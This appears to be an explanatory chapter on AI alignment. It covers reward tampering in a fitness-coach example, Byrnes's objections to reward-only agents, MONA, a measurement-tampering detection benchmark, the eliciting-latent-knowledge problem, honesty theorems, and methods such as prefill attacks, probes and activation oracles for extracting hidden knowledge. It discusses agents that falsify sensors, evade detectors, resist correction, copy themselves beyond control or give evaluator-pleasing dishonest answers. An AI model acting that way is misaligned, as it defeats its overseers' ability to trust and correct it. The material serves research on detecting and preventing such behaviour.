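| Reward rule | Good coaching | Corrupted counter |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.84 | 1.38 |
| Equal weights, with steps above 10,000 ignored | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 20% on steps, 80% on sleep | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 5% on steps, 95% on sleep | 0.87 | 0.81 |

A user who sees only the dashboard has no reason to complain about 20,000 steps. They may well complain about 6 hours of sleep, which would lead the system to move weight from steps to sleep. Good coaching earns more than the corrupted day only once the weight on steps falls below about 9%, and by then the agent has little reason to get anyone walking. If the sleep tracker is also corrupted and shows 10 hours, the false readings are higher than the accurate ones on both measures, so the corrupted day earns more under any positive weights.

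User feedback can correct the reward only when the user knows something the dashboard doesn't show. Someone who spent the day at a desk knows that a count of 20,000 steps is wrong, and a system could use that knowledge by asking "Did you go for a walk today?" A satisfaction score based on the dashboard adds no such knowledge, so the upper level of the scheme has the same problem as RLHF with evaluators who see only part of what happened.

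### Can people correct the reward in time?

Silver and Sutton accept that agents acting on their own for long periods give people fewer opportunities to intervene, and that agents that think less like people may be harder to interpret. Part of their answer is that people can correct a bad reward by trial and error. In the thought experiment of a machine that turns everything into paperclips, they expect signs of human concern to change the reward before the machine uses up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people revise the goals they set for one another when somebody games them, and they concede that it carries "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Silver described the same idea on a DeepMind podcast in April 2025, saying that a system would change its combination of signals once it began to distress people, and that the field had not yet achieved this.

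Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, argues that the scheme would fail with very capable agents. His first objection is specification gaming, also called reward hacking. In a well-known case, an agent playing a boat-racing game scored points by spinning in circles while on fire instead of finishing the course. Similarly, a coach rewarded based on exercise data could earn more reward than any honest coach by forcing its user to exercise all day. If the reward function also penalized signs of distress, the coach could avoid the penalty either by no longer causing distress or by keeping the signs from reaching the reward function.

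Byrnes restates the problem in *Foom & Doom 2* and expects such failures to come "roaring back" because designers write reward functions in code, not natural language. A designer can ask a person to "help me get fit, within reason", but code needs an exact rule for what is reasonable. This argument is weaker when a language model does the grading, since it can read such an instruction. However, a grader can apply the instruction only to the evidence it receives, and the experiments on OpenAI's o3 above suggest that training can teach a model to aim for the grader's approval.

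Byrnes's second difficulty is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that fits its past rewards but differs from the reward function in new situations. Many reinforcement learning agents choose between plans with a value function, a learned estimate of how much reward will follow. The reward function has an effect only after the agent has acted. The value function's estimates closely match the reward function in ordinary situations, but they may not for an inventive plan, which is unlike the situations in which the agent learned them.

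Byrnes illustrates this with people who refuse an addictive drug. Taking it would strongly activate the brain's reward system, but they never try it because they think it's a bad idea. Some people with an addiction even take medicines that make the drug less rewarding, changing their own reward to suit their values. This is admirable in a person, but the designer of an artificial agent is in the position of the reward system. An agent that protected its learned goals this way would resist the corrections that Silver and Sutton rely on.

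In the coaching example, "the user gets fitter" and "the dashboard shows high numbers" both predict reward as long as the sensors work. An agent could learn either goal, and its behaviour would be the same until it could tamper with the readings. If it did tamper, a later correction could change what it did next time, but would come too late for a plan that people could not reverse, such as copying itself to computers outside their control.

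### When fixing visible faults stops working

Developers already deal with both difficulties by running the agent, looking for bad behaviour, changing the reward or the training environment, and running it again. Byrnes accepts that this works now and expects it to keep working for some time. He thinks it will fail once an agent plans well enough to treat correction as an obstacle. Such an agent would anticipate being corrected and avoid it by behaving well while anyone might intervene.

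This process can give false reassurance even if the agent isn't scheming. Suppose a reward has 20 faults, 16 of which cause behaviour that people can see. Once the developers fix those 16, they find nothing wrong in tests, but the other 4 faults remain. The agent's test results have therefore improved much more than its behaviour.

Others expect the important problems to be visible. Rohin Shah, who heads work on artificial general intelligence safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, gave this view in an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, recorded in December 2025. Shah thinks researchers can already make progress by trial and error on overseeing superhuman systems and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He sees some remaining risk when AI systems become powerful enough to take over, because their earlier good behaviour may not continue. Shah was not replying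 to Byrnes, and both think repeated testing and fixing is useful. They differ over how much people can learn from it about agents more capable than any yet tested.

Byrnes's last objection concerns the upper level of the scheme. Suppose the system can choose among reward functions with a hundred adjustable weights. If every one of these functions leads to dangerous behaviour when a capable agent pursues it, no method of choosing the weights will help. The coach with two corrupted sensors is a small example, since false readings scored highest under every weighting. If user feedback is the overall reward, as in Silver and Sutton's footnote, a capable agent could increase it by manipulating or coercing the user.

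This objection depends on what the agent can do. If the coach could not influence the sensors or coerce the user, some weightings would be quite safe, and feedback could help find them. Byrnes is discussing agents that can outplan the people in charge of them, and for those the designer has to name a reward that stays safe. He thinks one probably exists, because some very capable people are also kind, but says that no one, including him, has found it yet.

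### Ineffable Intelligence

Byrnes does not apply all of this to present language models, which learn much of their behaviour by imitating human text. He accepts that a model that seems kind may have learned some of that kindness from people. An agent that learns almost entirely from reward would lack this source of kindness.

Silver has since started a London company, Ineffable Intelligence, to build agents of this kind. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, he wants it to create an "endlessly learning superintelligence". Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, Europe's largest seed investment ever. By September it had hired six people it calls cofounders, four of them former DeepMind colleagues of Silver's. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*,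 Huang and Lin, two partners at the investment firm Sequoia, write that the company will use no human data and no pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from existing text. Its agent will learn from its own actions "in a world built to teach it".

If that world is a simulation, its builders can read its true state directly. They could compute rewards without relying on sensors inside the simulation and tell exactly when a reading was false. They would lose this advantage when the agent began to act in the physical world. Huang and Lin name the "Era of Experience" as Ineffable's guide, so the objections to the two-level scheme would apply to the company if it uses that scheme for alignment.

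### Rewarding only plans that people can follow

Google DeepMind researchers have studied a more cautious option called MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a task reinforces all the steps that led to it, including early steps whose purpose nobody understood. Under MONA, each step receives only its own immediate reward and an overseer's rating of how useful it looks for the future, so later results do not reinforce it.

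For example, suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and its final reward is the share of tests passed. Its programs pass 60% of thorough tests on average and all feeble ones. Ordinary training therefore favours feeble tests, which lead to a reward of 1 instead of 0.6. Under MONA, an overseer reads the tests before the program exists and gives a reward of 0.8 for thorough tests and 0.2 for feeble ones. The later test results don't affect the reward for writing the tests, so the agent learns to write thorough ones.

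A drawback of MONA is that the agent cannot learn a good plan if people fail to see that it is good. Suppose two weeks of rest before harder training would raise the fitness user's true daily score from 0.84 to 0.95 over three months. If the overseer rates the rest plan 0.3 and a familiar walking plan 0.7, a MONA coach will always choose walking. The overseer could run a trial of the rest plan and revise the ratings, but the agent could not discover the plan's value by itself. Silver and Sutton want agents to find strategies that people would not have thought of, whereas MONA is based on the view that strategies people cannot follow are dangerous. Byrnes considers MONA too restrictive because he thinks very capable AI probably needs long-term goals.

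MONA also gives less protection against tampering that is rewarded immediately. If each step lasts one day, the coach still earns 1.38 when it can corrupt the counter and collect the reward on the same day. The overseer's rating will stop this only if the overseer can tell what the action did. MONA is therefore most useful when tampering takes several steps and the early ones look pointless or suspicious to a person.

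### A benchmark for detecting tampering

Whichever reward they choose, developers need a way to tell whether the outcome is good or only the readings are. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research built an early set of tests for this in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). They hoped that a model that can predict the readings also represents internally whether the outcome really happened. A detector might then use that representation to identify tampering.

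Each case in the datasets describes a situation and comes with several yes-or-no measurements of one outcome. Some cases belong to a trusted set, in which people understand events well enough to know the measurements are right. A company might have such cases from an early stage of training, when its agent was still imitating people. The rest belong to an untrusted set, which covers a wider range of behaviour. An untrusted case whose measurements are all positive is either a real positive, in which the outcome happened, or a fake positive, in which it didn't. The detector has to tell these apart without access to the true outcome of any untrusted case.

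In the simplest dataset, a short program puts a diamond in a vault, and a robber and a protector then change what is there. Three checks measure the shine, hardness and text description of the contents. In one fake positive, all three checks pass even though the diamond is gone. An equally hard rock satisfies the hardness check, and changes to the vault make the other two checks pass.

| Dataset | Outcome to detect | Measurements | How the techniques did |
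|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The diamond is still there | Shine, hardness, description | Four beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story reaches its profit target | Bank website, call to the bank, transaction records | Three beat the baselines |
| Text properties | A text meets a given condition | Three features of a rewritten version | Two beat the baselines |
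| Function correctness | A program is correct | Results of the test cases | None beat the baselines |

Roger and colleagues scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a detector gives three real positives scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two fake positives scores of 0.6 and 0.3. The real positive has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

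### How the detectors work

The simplest baseline trains only on the trusted cases and relies on what it learns generalizing to the others. Another trains a model to predict all the measurements and relies on the model being less confident when the measurements are false. Most of the other techniques start with this second model and add a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input.

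The technique that did best on the stories needs several measurements, because it treats conflicts between them as evidence of tampering. If two checks find a diamond and the third doesn't, something has probably interfered with at least one of them. The probe learns to distinguish untrusted cases with conflicting measurements from trusted ones. The researchers then apply it to cases in which all the measurements agree, where successful tampering may have left similar traces inside the model.

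A second technique, dirtiness probing, learns to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, assuming that fake positives will look stranger than real ones. A third finds the direction in the model's internal activity that best indicates whether all the measurements are positive, removes it, and then trains a probe on the trusted cases. Since that direction is the same for real and fake positives, the probe has to use something else, which may be whether the measured outcome really occurred. The last technique, exclusion fine-tuning, leaves out part of the untrusted data when it trains the model to predict the combined result, so the model has less opportunity to learn that tampering also makes all the measurements positive.

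The results were mixed. On the stories, probes trained only on trusted cases scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rank fake successes above real ones. Roger and colleagues describe their best results inconsistently. In their discussion, they write that some techniques almost matched a probe trained on the true answers, both for the diamond and for the stories, but in their account of the individual experiments, they write that none came close on either. We can safely conclude only that several techniques found a useful signal on these two datasets. It is unclear how close they came to matching the probe trained on the true answers.

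The approach needs a model that predicts measurements well, which may explain the weaker results on the other two datasets. The model predicted individual measurements with an AUROC of 0.97 on the diamond dataset but only 0.77 on function correctness. The two datasets with weaker results also contain no failed tampering attempts that leave strong evidence, which Roger and colleagues consider a serious departure from realistic cases.

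### What a detection score is worth

A detector with a good score can still let many fake successes through. In the diamond training data, 2,000 of the 20,000 untrusted cases are fake successes and 8,000 are real ones, so one in five cases with perfect readings is fake. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 10% of the real successes. It flags 2,600 cases, including 800 false alarms that someone has to deal with, and passes 7,400, of which 200 are fake. This lowers the share of fakes among the cases that pass from 20% to 2.7%.

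An agent can also tamper with measurements when the outcome is good. A coach might get its user to walk 10,000 steps and also corrupt the step counter, in case the user walks less tomorrow. Roger and colleagues left such cases out of the diamond validation data because a detector could reasonably classify them either way. A company should treat them as failures of oversight, since its readings no longer depend on the outcome.

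The benchmark's detectors used older language models, with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters. Its examples of tampering were written or generated for the benchmark, and no agent was trying to avoid detection. Roger and colleagues recommend testing detectors against agents that have an incentive to evade them, the condition that matters most in practice. If developers subtract the detector's score from the reward, the score becomes one more measurement that the agent can learn to influence. Keeping the detector out of training avoids that direct pressure, but the detector can still gradually become less useful if developers repeatedly discard the agents it flags and keep those it misses.

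### More sensors, independent sensors and later audits

Adding sensors makes tampering harder and failed attempts easier to detect. Suppose the warehouse beam has three sensors, and a disturbance has a 20% chance of making each one wrongly report a sound beam. If the sensors fail independently, there is a 0.8% chance that all three fail and a 48% chance that only one or two do, which makes the readings conflict. An overseer with a single sensor would be wrong 20% of the time and would have no conflicting readings to investigate.

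These figures change if the sensors share a weak point. If all three send their data through one computer, and there is a 5% chance that a fault there falsifies everything, the chance of three false readings rises from 0.8% to about 5.8%. With ten sensors, the chance that all are false is still about 5%, because they all use the same computer. Adding one sensor with its own power supply and data connection, out of the agent's reach, helps more than adding seven of the same kind. It also helps if the new sensor measures something physically different, because whatever falsifies a strain gauge's reading may not affect a surveyor's level.

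An independent sensor is especially useful if its readings never enter the reward. The fitness company could exclude a monthly timed walk from the coach's reward and use it only as a check. If recorded steps rise from 8,000 to 20,000 a day and the user's time doesn't improve, the company has reason to inspect the step counter. Other warning signs are readings that jump just after the agent gains access to a new system, and sensors that used to disagree slightly but now match exactly. All of these signs can have innocent causes, so they justify investigating but don't prove tampering.

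A later audit can establish the outcome itself, but with a delay. An inspector might climb up to the beam, or a clinic might test the user's fitness. Auditing days at random can also remove the agent's incentive to tamper. In the first version of the coaching example, a corrupted day earns about 0.54 points more than a good one. If every audit of a corrupted day detects the corruption and deducts a penalty, the average penalty per corrupted day has to exceed 0.54. The penalty must therefore be at least about 11 points if the company audits 5% of days, or about 2.7 if it audits 20%. The agent must not be able to predict the audits, or it will learn to behave well only on those days.

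Rare tampering takes many audits to find. If the agent tampers on 1% of days, auditing 100 random days gives a 63% chance of including at least one day with tampering, and auditing 300 gives a 95% chance. Audits also cannot undo harm, so a company that relies on them should prevent the agent from taking irreversible actions until the audits are finished.

Each audited case also gives the company a known answer for testing its detectors. In some tasks, people can get such answers even for untrusted cases. An inspector can measure a beam months after the drone reported on it, for example. Roger and colleagues assumed that nobody could get these answers, because people do not understand untrusted cases well enough. That assumption is too pessimistic for the beam but holds for some other tasks, since no later visit can establish what the drone's laser registered behind a wall that has since come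 down.

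## Why correct feedback does not guarantee honest answers

When a wall has come down and inspectors can no longer look behind it, the warehouse company can still ask the drone that scanned the space what was there. Honest answers would help in the earlier examples too. A user could ask whether an installation failed even though the log is empty, and a fitness company could ask its coach whether the step counter was right. But people have to train the agent to answer questions, and they can grade its answers only when they know the right ones.

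Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, usually shortened to ELK, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment. A solution would be a way to train an AI system to report what it knows, including facts hidden from the people asking.

### The vault and the fooled camera

In their thought experiment, a building full of sensors and machinery protects a diamond. An AI system runs the machinery, and the owner watches the diamond through a camera. The core of the system is a predictor, which uses the video so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People rate predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for the actions whose predicted video that model rates highest. The owner never has to understand the actions, which may be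 too complicated to follow.

Some sequences of actions would replace the diamond with a convincing fake or make the camera show a false picture. The search may choose them because their predicted videos look perfect. But to predict what the camera would show, the predictor almost certainly had to work out what had happened to the camera or the diamond, so the system contains the information the owner needs. If it answered "no" to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", the owner could reject the plan even if nobody understood how the trick worked. The owner could instead keep adding sensors, but Christiano and colleagues think this is an unnecessarily dangerous way to protect a diamond from its own security system.

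Developers can add a reporter, a part of the model that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions in words. They train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is clumsy enough for people to see. They hope the reporter will also answer correctly when the tampering is too clever for people to notice.

Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator puts the predictor's own estimate of where the diamond is into words. The human simulator ignores that estimate and answers with what a person watching the predicted video would conclude. Both report tampering that a person would notice. When the tampering would fool a person, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator answers that it is safe.

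Mistakes in the training answers make this worse. If people mislabel 20 of 10,000 cases in a predictable way, the direct translator matches 9,980 labels and the human simulator can match all 10,000, so training favours the simulator. Christiano and colleagues think developers could probably deal with such errors, for example by penalising only answers that people are confident are wrong, and by training another AI to point out what a person may have missed. They worry more about the case without mistakes, because both reporters then match every label and the labels do not determine which one training will produce.

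### Proposed fixes and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test ideas in a game where a "builder" proposes a way of training the reporter and a "breaker" describes a plausible situation in which that training would still produce a human simulator. They reject a proposal after a single such counterexample, because they want a method that works however capable AI becomes. A counterexample therefore shows that a method could fail, but not how often it would.

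One proposal is to have a person run the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then supply the correct answers. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, but an observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the wrong answer and loses reward. But training could instead produce a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred flaws. This reporter would detect any trick a human operator could devise, but would still answer "safe" when the AI exploited a fact about transistors that no person knows.

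Developers could respond by using AI assistants to teach people more about the world, so that human operators could devise such attacks and label them correctly. This strategy could fail because training a network may take less computing power than any process that gives people the same knowledge. For example, a model that predicts how proteins fold may take much less computing power to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. People would then know less than the predictor unless developers used far more computing power on explanations than on the predictor itself. A reporter that simulated the best-informed person developers could produce with the computing power available would still match every label.

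Better labels may never separate the two reporters, so Christiano and colleagues also look for differences in how they produce the same answers. The predictor computes the video last, after the events that cause it. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that a robber takes the diamond, but the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed what the camera will show. Training could therefore penalise a reporter for relying on late stages of the predictor's calculation.

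This fails if the robber tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will be able to tell. Once the robber controls the camera, a person is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the robber will take it. A reporter that stops as soon as it can establish either the truth or what a person will believe can then answer "safe". It relies on less of the calculation than an honest reporter would, so it incurs a smaller penalty.

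The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then offered prizes for new ideas and, according to its *ELK prize results*, awarded $274,000 to 56 of the 197 proposals it received. Some proposals reward a reporter for answers that vary with the predictor's internal state, because a human simulator must give the same answer about any two situations that look identical on camera, while a direct translator can give different answers. But a reporter could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the video. Its answers would then vary without depending on what had happened.

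Christiano and colleagues were still fairly hopeful, because several of these fixes make a human simulator's task harder. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. Four and a half years later, Friedl and colleagues state exactly what correct feedback can and cannot guarantee, but they do not offer a solution.

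### Defining honesty and truthfulness

Friedl and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, the arrow diagrams introduced with the weather reporter. Circles stand for facts about the world, squares for decisions and diamonds for rewards. Each circle has probabilities that depend on the circles with arrows into it. In the weather diagram, no arrow runs from sunshine to the reward, because sunshine is latent for the developers.

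A change of conditions replaces the probabilities for some of the facts. For example, moving the weather reporter to a hotter country changes the temperatures, and jamming the wind gauge changes how its measurement depends on the wind. An agent is robustly capable over a set of conditions if it earns the highest possible average reward under each of them.

The definitions need two diagrams, one of the world as it is and one of the world as the agent represents it. The agent's beliefs are the probabilities in the second diagram, so the definitions do not depend on whether the agent is conscious. Suppose someone asks about a variable Y and the agent answers y. The answer is truthful if Y really equals y. It is honest if y is the most probable value according to the agent's own model, given what it has observed:

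Pr_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | observations) for every possible value ŷ.

A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will occasionally repeat a mistaken call, which is honest but not truthful. A referee who overrules a correct call because they wrongly believe the linesmen have taken bribes is also honest.

This definition requires a best guess but no statement of confidence. If the vault's system estimates a 40% chance that the diamond has gone, it is honest when it answers that the diamond is there, although the owner would want to hear about the 40%. Friedl and colleagues chose the definition partly because language models mostly make plain assertions. They contrast ELK with proper scoring rules, which check each forecast against the outcome and reward forecasters most for stating the probabilities they believe. A solution to ELK, however, has to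 produce an agent that stays honest after training, when there may be nobody checking or rewarding its answers.

### When honest answers are also true

Developers usually cannot read an agent's beliefs, so they cannot reward honesty directly. They can reward true answers to questions they can check. Theorem 4.1 shows that if the agent's observations determine the value of Y and the agent is capable enough, its honest answers about Y are exactly the true ones, so rewarding true answers is the same as rewarding honest ones.

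The proof relies on Richens and Everitt, who showed that an agent's model of the world gets closer to the true causal model as the agent gets closer to earning the best possible reward under a wide range of changed conditions. If the observations determine Y, the true model gives the correct value a probability of 1. Once the agent's model is close enough to the true one, it gives that value a probability above 50%, so the agent's best guess is correct.

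Theorem 4.1 applies only when the observations determine the answer, and for many questions about latent variables they don't. In the earlier example, a reading of 15°C made the probability of sunshine 87%, so an honest agent would say "sunny" and be wrong on 13% of such days. Rewarding true answers would still encourage honesty here, since an agent that always gives its best guess is right most often. But the developers would need a way to find out whether the sun had shone.

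### A constructed example: the jammed wind gauge

Suppose developers ask the weather reporter each day whether it was windy. An evaluator reads the same weather report as the agent, decides on the right answer, and gives the agent 1 point if its answer matches. An evaluation simulator is an agent that always gives the answer it expects the evaluator to reach. This term is more general than "human simulator" because the evaluator might be a program.

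On 1,000 training days the wind gauge works. The evaluator is always right, and the honest agent and the evaluation simulator both score 1,000.

After training, the gauge jams at zero for 50 days, 40 of them windy. Both agents have information that the gauge has jammed, but the evaluator does not. The evaluation simulator answers "no wind" on all 50 days, because that is what the evaluator would conclude from the report. The honest agent ignores the gauge and estimates the wind from temperature and rainfall. If it correctly identifies 34 of the 40 windy days and 8 of the 10 calm ones, it answers "no wind" on 14 days and is right on 8 of them.

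| | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Points on the 1,000 training days | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True answers on the 50 days with a jammed gauge | 42 | 10 |
| Answers on those 50 days that the evaluator would mark correct | 14 | 50 |

The honest agent's 8 wrong answers are honest mistakes. The evaluator would still judge this agent much worse than the simulator, and would see nothing odd in the simulator's answers, which always agree with the gauge.

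### Perfect feedback in training

Theorem 5.2 generalises the example. It assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes under the training conditions but makes at least one under some other condition. If the training method does not favour some agents over others among those that are robustly capable in training, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

To prove this, Friedl and colleagues compare an agent whose goal is to give the answer most likely to be true with one whose goal is to give the answer the evaluator would reach. As long as the evaluator makes no mistakes, the same behaviour is best for both goals. The second agent therefore does perfectly in training, which gives an indifferent method no basis for rejecting it. When the evaluator is wrong, the two goals require different answers, and the second agent gives the evaluator's. This is a case of goal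 misgeneralisation, the problem Byrnes raised about learned goals.

More training data of the same kind does not help, because after 100,000 days with a working gauge, the two agents would each have 100,000 points.

### Mistakes that an agent can learn

The developers might try to solve the problem by adding the 50 days with a jammed gauge to the training data. This makes the problem worse if the evaluator still doesn't know about the jam, because the evaluation simulator now scores 1,050 and the honest agent 1,014, so training favours the simulator.

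An evaluator's mistakes are learnable if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's conclusion, given what the agent can observe, sometimes differs from its best guess about the truth. By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every agent that is robustly capable there is a dishonest evaluation simulator. Answers are rewarded for matching the evaluator's, so an agent that gets as much reward as possible must match the evaluator even where the evaluator is predictably wrong. An agent this capable also models the world accurately enough to believe a different answer in those cases.

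Random mistakes need not do this damage. Suppose the evaluator is wrong one day in ten, and nothing the agent observes indicates which days. The answer most likely to be true is then also the one the evaluator is most likely to reach, so honest answers still earn the most reward. Developers should therefore worry more about a few errors that follow a pattern, such as those caused by a blind spot all their evaluators share, than about a larger number of random ones.

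Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 rely on Richens and Everitt's result and share its restrictions. They hold for almost all environments in which the agent makes a single decision and its answer affects the reward directly but changes nothing else that the reward depends on. For example, they don't cover a drone whose report leads the company to close an aisle if the drone's reward also depends on what happens in that aisle.

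A better remedy is to give the evaluator readings from a second weather station. If these always show the true wind, the honest agent scores 1,042 over the 1,050 days and the original simulator only 1,010. But a new simulator that predicts what an evaluator with both stations would conclude also scores 1,042, because its best guess about that conclusion is the same as its best guess about the wind. It would differ from the honest agent only when both stations misled the evaluator. The vault's human operator had the same effect, since better labels eliminated one simulator but left a better-informed one.

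The second station can also help test a trained agent. The developers could jam the gauge on purpose on 20 windy days, give the agent the information it needs to notice, and keep the second station's readings to themselves. The simulator from the first version of training would say "no wind" on all 20 days, while the honest agent would say it on about 3. Passing this test would be good evidence that an agent is not that simulator. It would be weaker evidence against a simulator that had learned to predict what the best-informed person checking its answers would conclude, because the people running the test know the truth, so it could pass too.

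### What the theorem rules out

Theorem 5.2 rules out a guarantee that training will produce an honest agent. It does not show that honest agents are impossible or even unlikely, or give the probability that training will produce an evaluation simulator. Friedl and colleagues call a training method indifferent between two agents if, as far as its developers know, it could produce either. A method that produced honest agents 99 times out of 100 could still meet that definition if its developers had no way of knowing that rate.

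Friedl and colleagues say in their abstract that their result applies to any feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour, but the theorem also requires the strategy to be indifferent between robustly capable agents. A learning algorithm that responds only to behaviour can still tend towards one kind of solution. If developers knew that theirs tended towards honest agents, the theorem would not apply to it.

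Whether real training has such a tendency is disputed. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, cite evidence that neural networks tend to learn simpler patterns first, which would favour honesty if honesty is simpler. Christiano and colleagues suggest that it may be, because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, whereas a direct translator needs only something like a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and people's. But they also note that as AI improves, the dictionary may grow with the complexity of the predictor, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. Honesty could then be the simpler solution for today's systems but the more complicated one for later systems, so success with present models would be limited evidence about more capable ones.

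The theorem also does not rule out methods that examine how an agent arrives at its answers. An honest agent and an evaluation simulator perform different calculations even when they behave identically in training, so a method that could distinguish those calculations would not depend on behaviour alone. ARC's executive director writes in *Returning to ARC* that the centre is now developing ways to find mechanistic explanations of what neural networks do, to detect misalignment.

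Other researchers try to make training favour honest answers. Harris and colleagues told a model during training how easily its evaluator could be swayed, then described a strict evaluator when they tested it. The model agreed with wrong answers to simple sums 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions, although three of the nine training runs did not produce the effect. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a system on text that distinguishes "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it learns to estimate whether X is true and not just what people say about it. Friedl and colleagues state that their own results apply to an earlier version of this design. Bengio and colleagues argue that their training favours factual explanation over imitation, which would mean that it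 is not indifferent. They present this as a premise that experiments must test, and they accept that ELK is "not fully resolved".

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so that every question refers to something in the agent's own model. The vault's predictor might instead represent what occupies each point in space and have no variable for "the diamond". The definition of honesty would then not apply to a question about the diamond until somebody worked out which combination of the predictor's variables corresponds to it. An agent may also have concepts with no human counterpart. The assumption makes the developers' task easier, so dropping it would not restore the guarantee that Theorem 5.2 rules out. Theorem 4.1 depends more heavily on the assumption, because without it a very capable agent could observe everything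 relevant and still have no belief about the diamond to report.

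## Methods for getting an agent to report what it knows

Feedback on an agent's answers cannot guarantee honesty, but developers can also examine the agent's internal calculations, change how it generalises from training, reward it separately for admitting faults, or build a system that only makes predictions.

Researchers need to know the right answer to score any of these methods, so they usually choose a fact they know and withhold it from whoever questions the model. The warehouse company could hang a weight from a beam until the beam sagged by 4 millimetres, then have an inspector who didn't know about the weight question the drone. A correct answer would show that the inspector could learn something new from the drone. It would be weaker evidence that the drone would report what it knows about beams nobody can measure, because whoever set up the test knows the sag, and a drone that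 simulates the best-informed person could also answer "4 millimetres".

### Models with planted secrets

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact while denying that they know it. One model gives hints about a secret word but never writes it. Another gives advice suited to a user of one gender but denies knowing the user's gender. A third follows instructions written in Base64, a way of encoding text, and never reveals them. A smaller language model, the auditor, then tries to guess the secret.

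The most effective techniques used only the model's input and output text. In a prefill attack, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it. Another technique has the model write the user's side of the conversation, where its training to keep secrets may not apply. Techniques that read the model's internal state also helped the auditor, but less.

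Prefilling is easy enough to try on any model, but it may work here because the researchers trained only the assistant role to keep the secret. An evaluation simulator might not have this weakness. If a researcher wrote "The truth about the diamond is that", it could continue with whatever a person watching the camera would believe.

### Probes for truth

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces each word. In 2022, Collin Burns and others looked for a probe that could find truth in the activations without any right answers to learn from. They paired each statement with its negation and searched for a probe whose probabilities for the two, p⁺ and p⁻, made this penalty small:

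(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term requires the probabilities to add up to 1. The second discourages answers of 50% each by giving probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 a penalty of 0.25, compared with 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Harris and colleagues cite this work as evidence that models often contain relevant knowledge before they reliably express it.

The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected in 2023 that such probes failed on simple variations, such as negated sentences, and that properties other than truth also meet these conditions. For example, if 90% of people watching the vault believe the diamond is there and 10% believe it is gone, a probe for what people believe gets the same penalty of 0.01 as a good probe for the truth.

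Alex Mallen and others later trained "quirky" models to make systematic errors when a particular name appeared in the prompt. Even then, probes could often recover the right answer from the models' activations. The researchers could tell which probes worked because they knew the right answers, so they could not check probes this way on a question nobody can answer.

### Asking questions about activations

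A probe answers one question, and someone has to train it for that question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained a second language model to answer any question about the first model's activations. They run the first model on a prompt, record its activations, and add them to the oracle's own activations at marked places in a question. If v is a recorded activation and h is the oracle's activation at that place, the oracle continues from

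h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. The formula gives v the same length as h before adding it, so activations from different sources have a similar influence.

The oracle learned from about a million examples with known answers, in which it answered questions about the instructions the first model had received, classified texts, and predicted words just before or after the recorded activations. Karvonen and colleagues then tested it on the models with planted secrets, whose activations it had never seen. It identified the encoded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier technique that read internal states, and the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4%. On one of the three kinds of secret, a technique that used only the model's text did better than the oracle.

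The researchers made these oracles from copies of the model saved before they planted the secret. If an agent learned to conceal something during its main training, its developer may have no copy from before then.

An oracle can also answer correctly without reading anything hidden, either by reconstructing the text around an activation and answering from that, which researchers call text inversion, or by using general knowledge. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the released oracles scored at or near chance on three tasks where reconstructing the text could not help. In one, the oracle had to predict the answer to a sum from activations recorded before the model wrote the answer, and it produced the same few numbers whatever the sum was.

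*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) found that some poor scores arise because many oracles answer "No" to almost everything, even though they give "Yes" a higher probability when it is correct. On a test for answers that flatter the user, the original oracle's accuracy was at chance level, 50%, but its AUROC was 0.83. Bauer and colleagues also improved the training, mainly with better questions, which raised the score on their own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance, but their oracles still often invent details.

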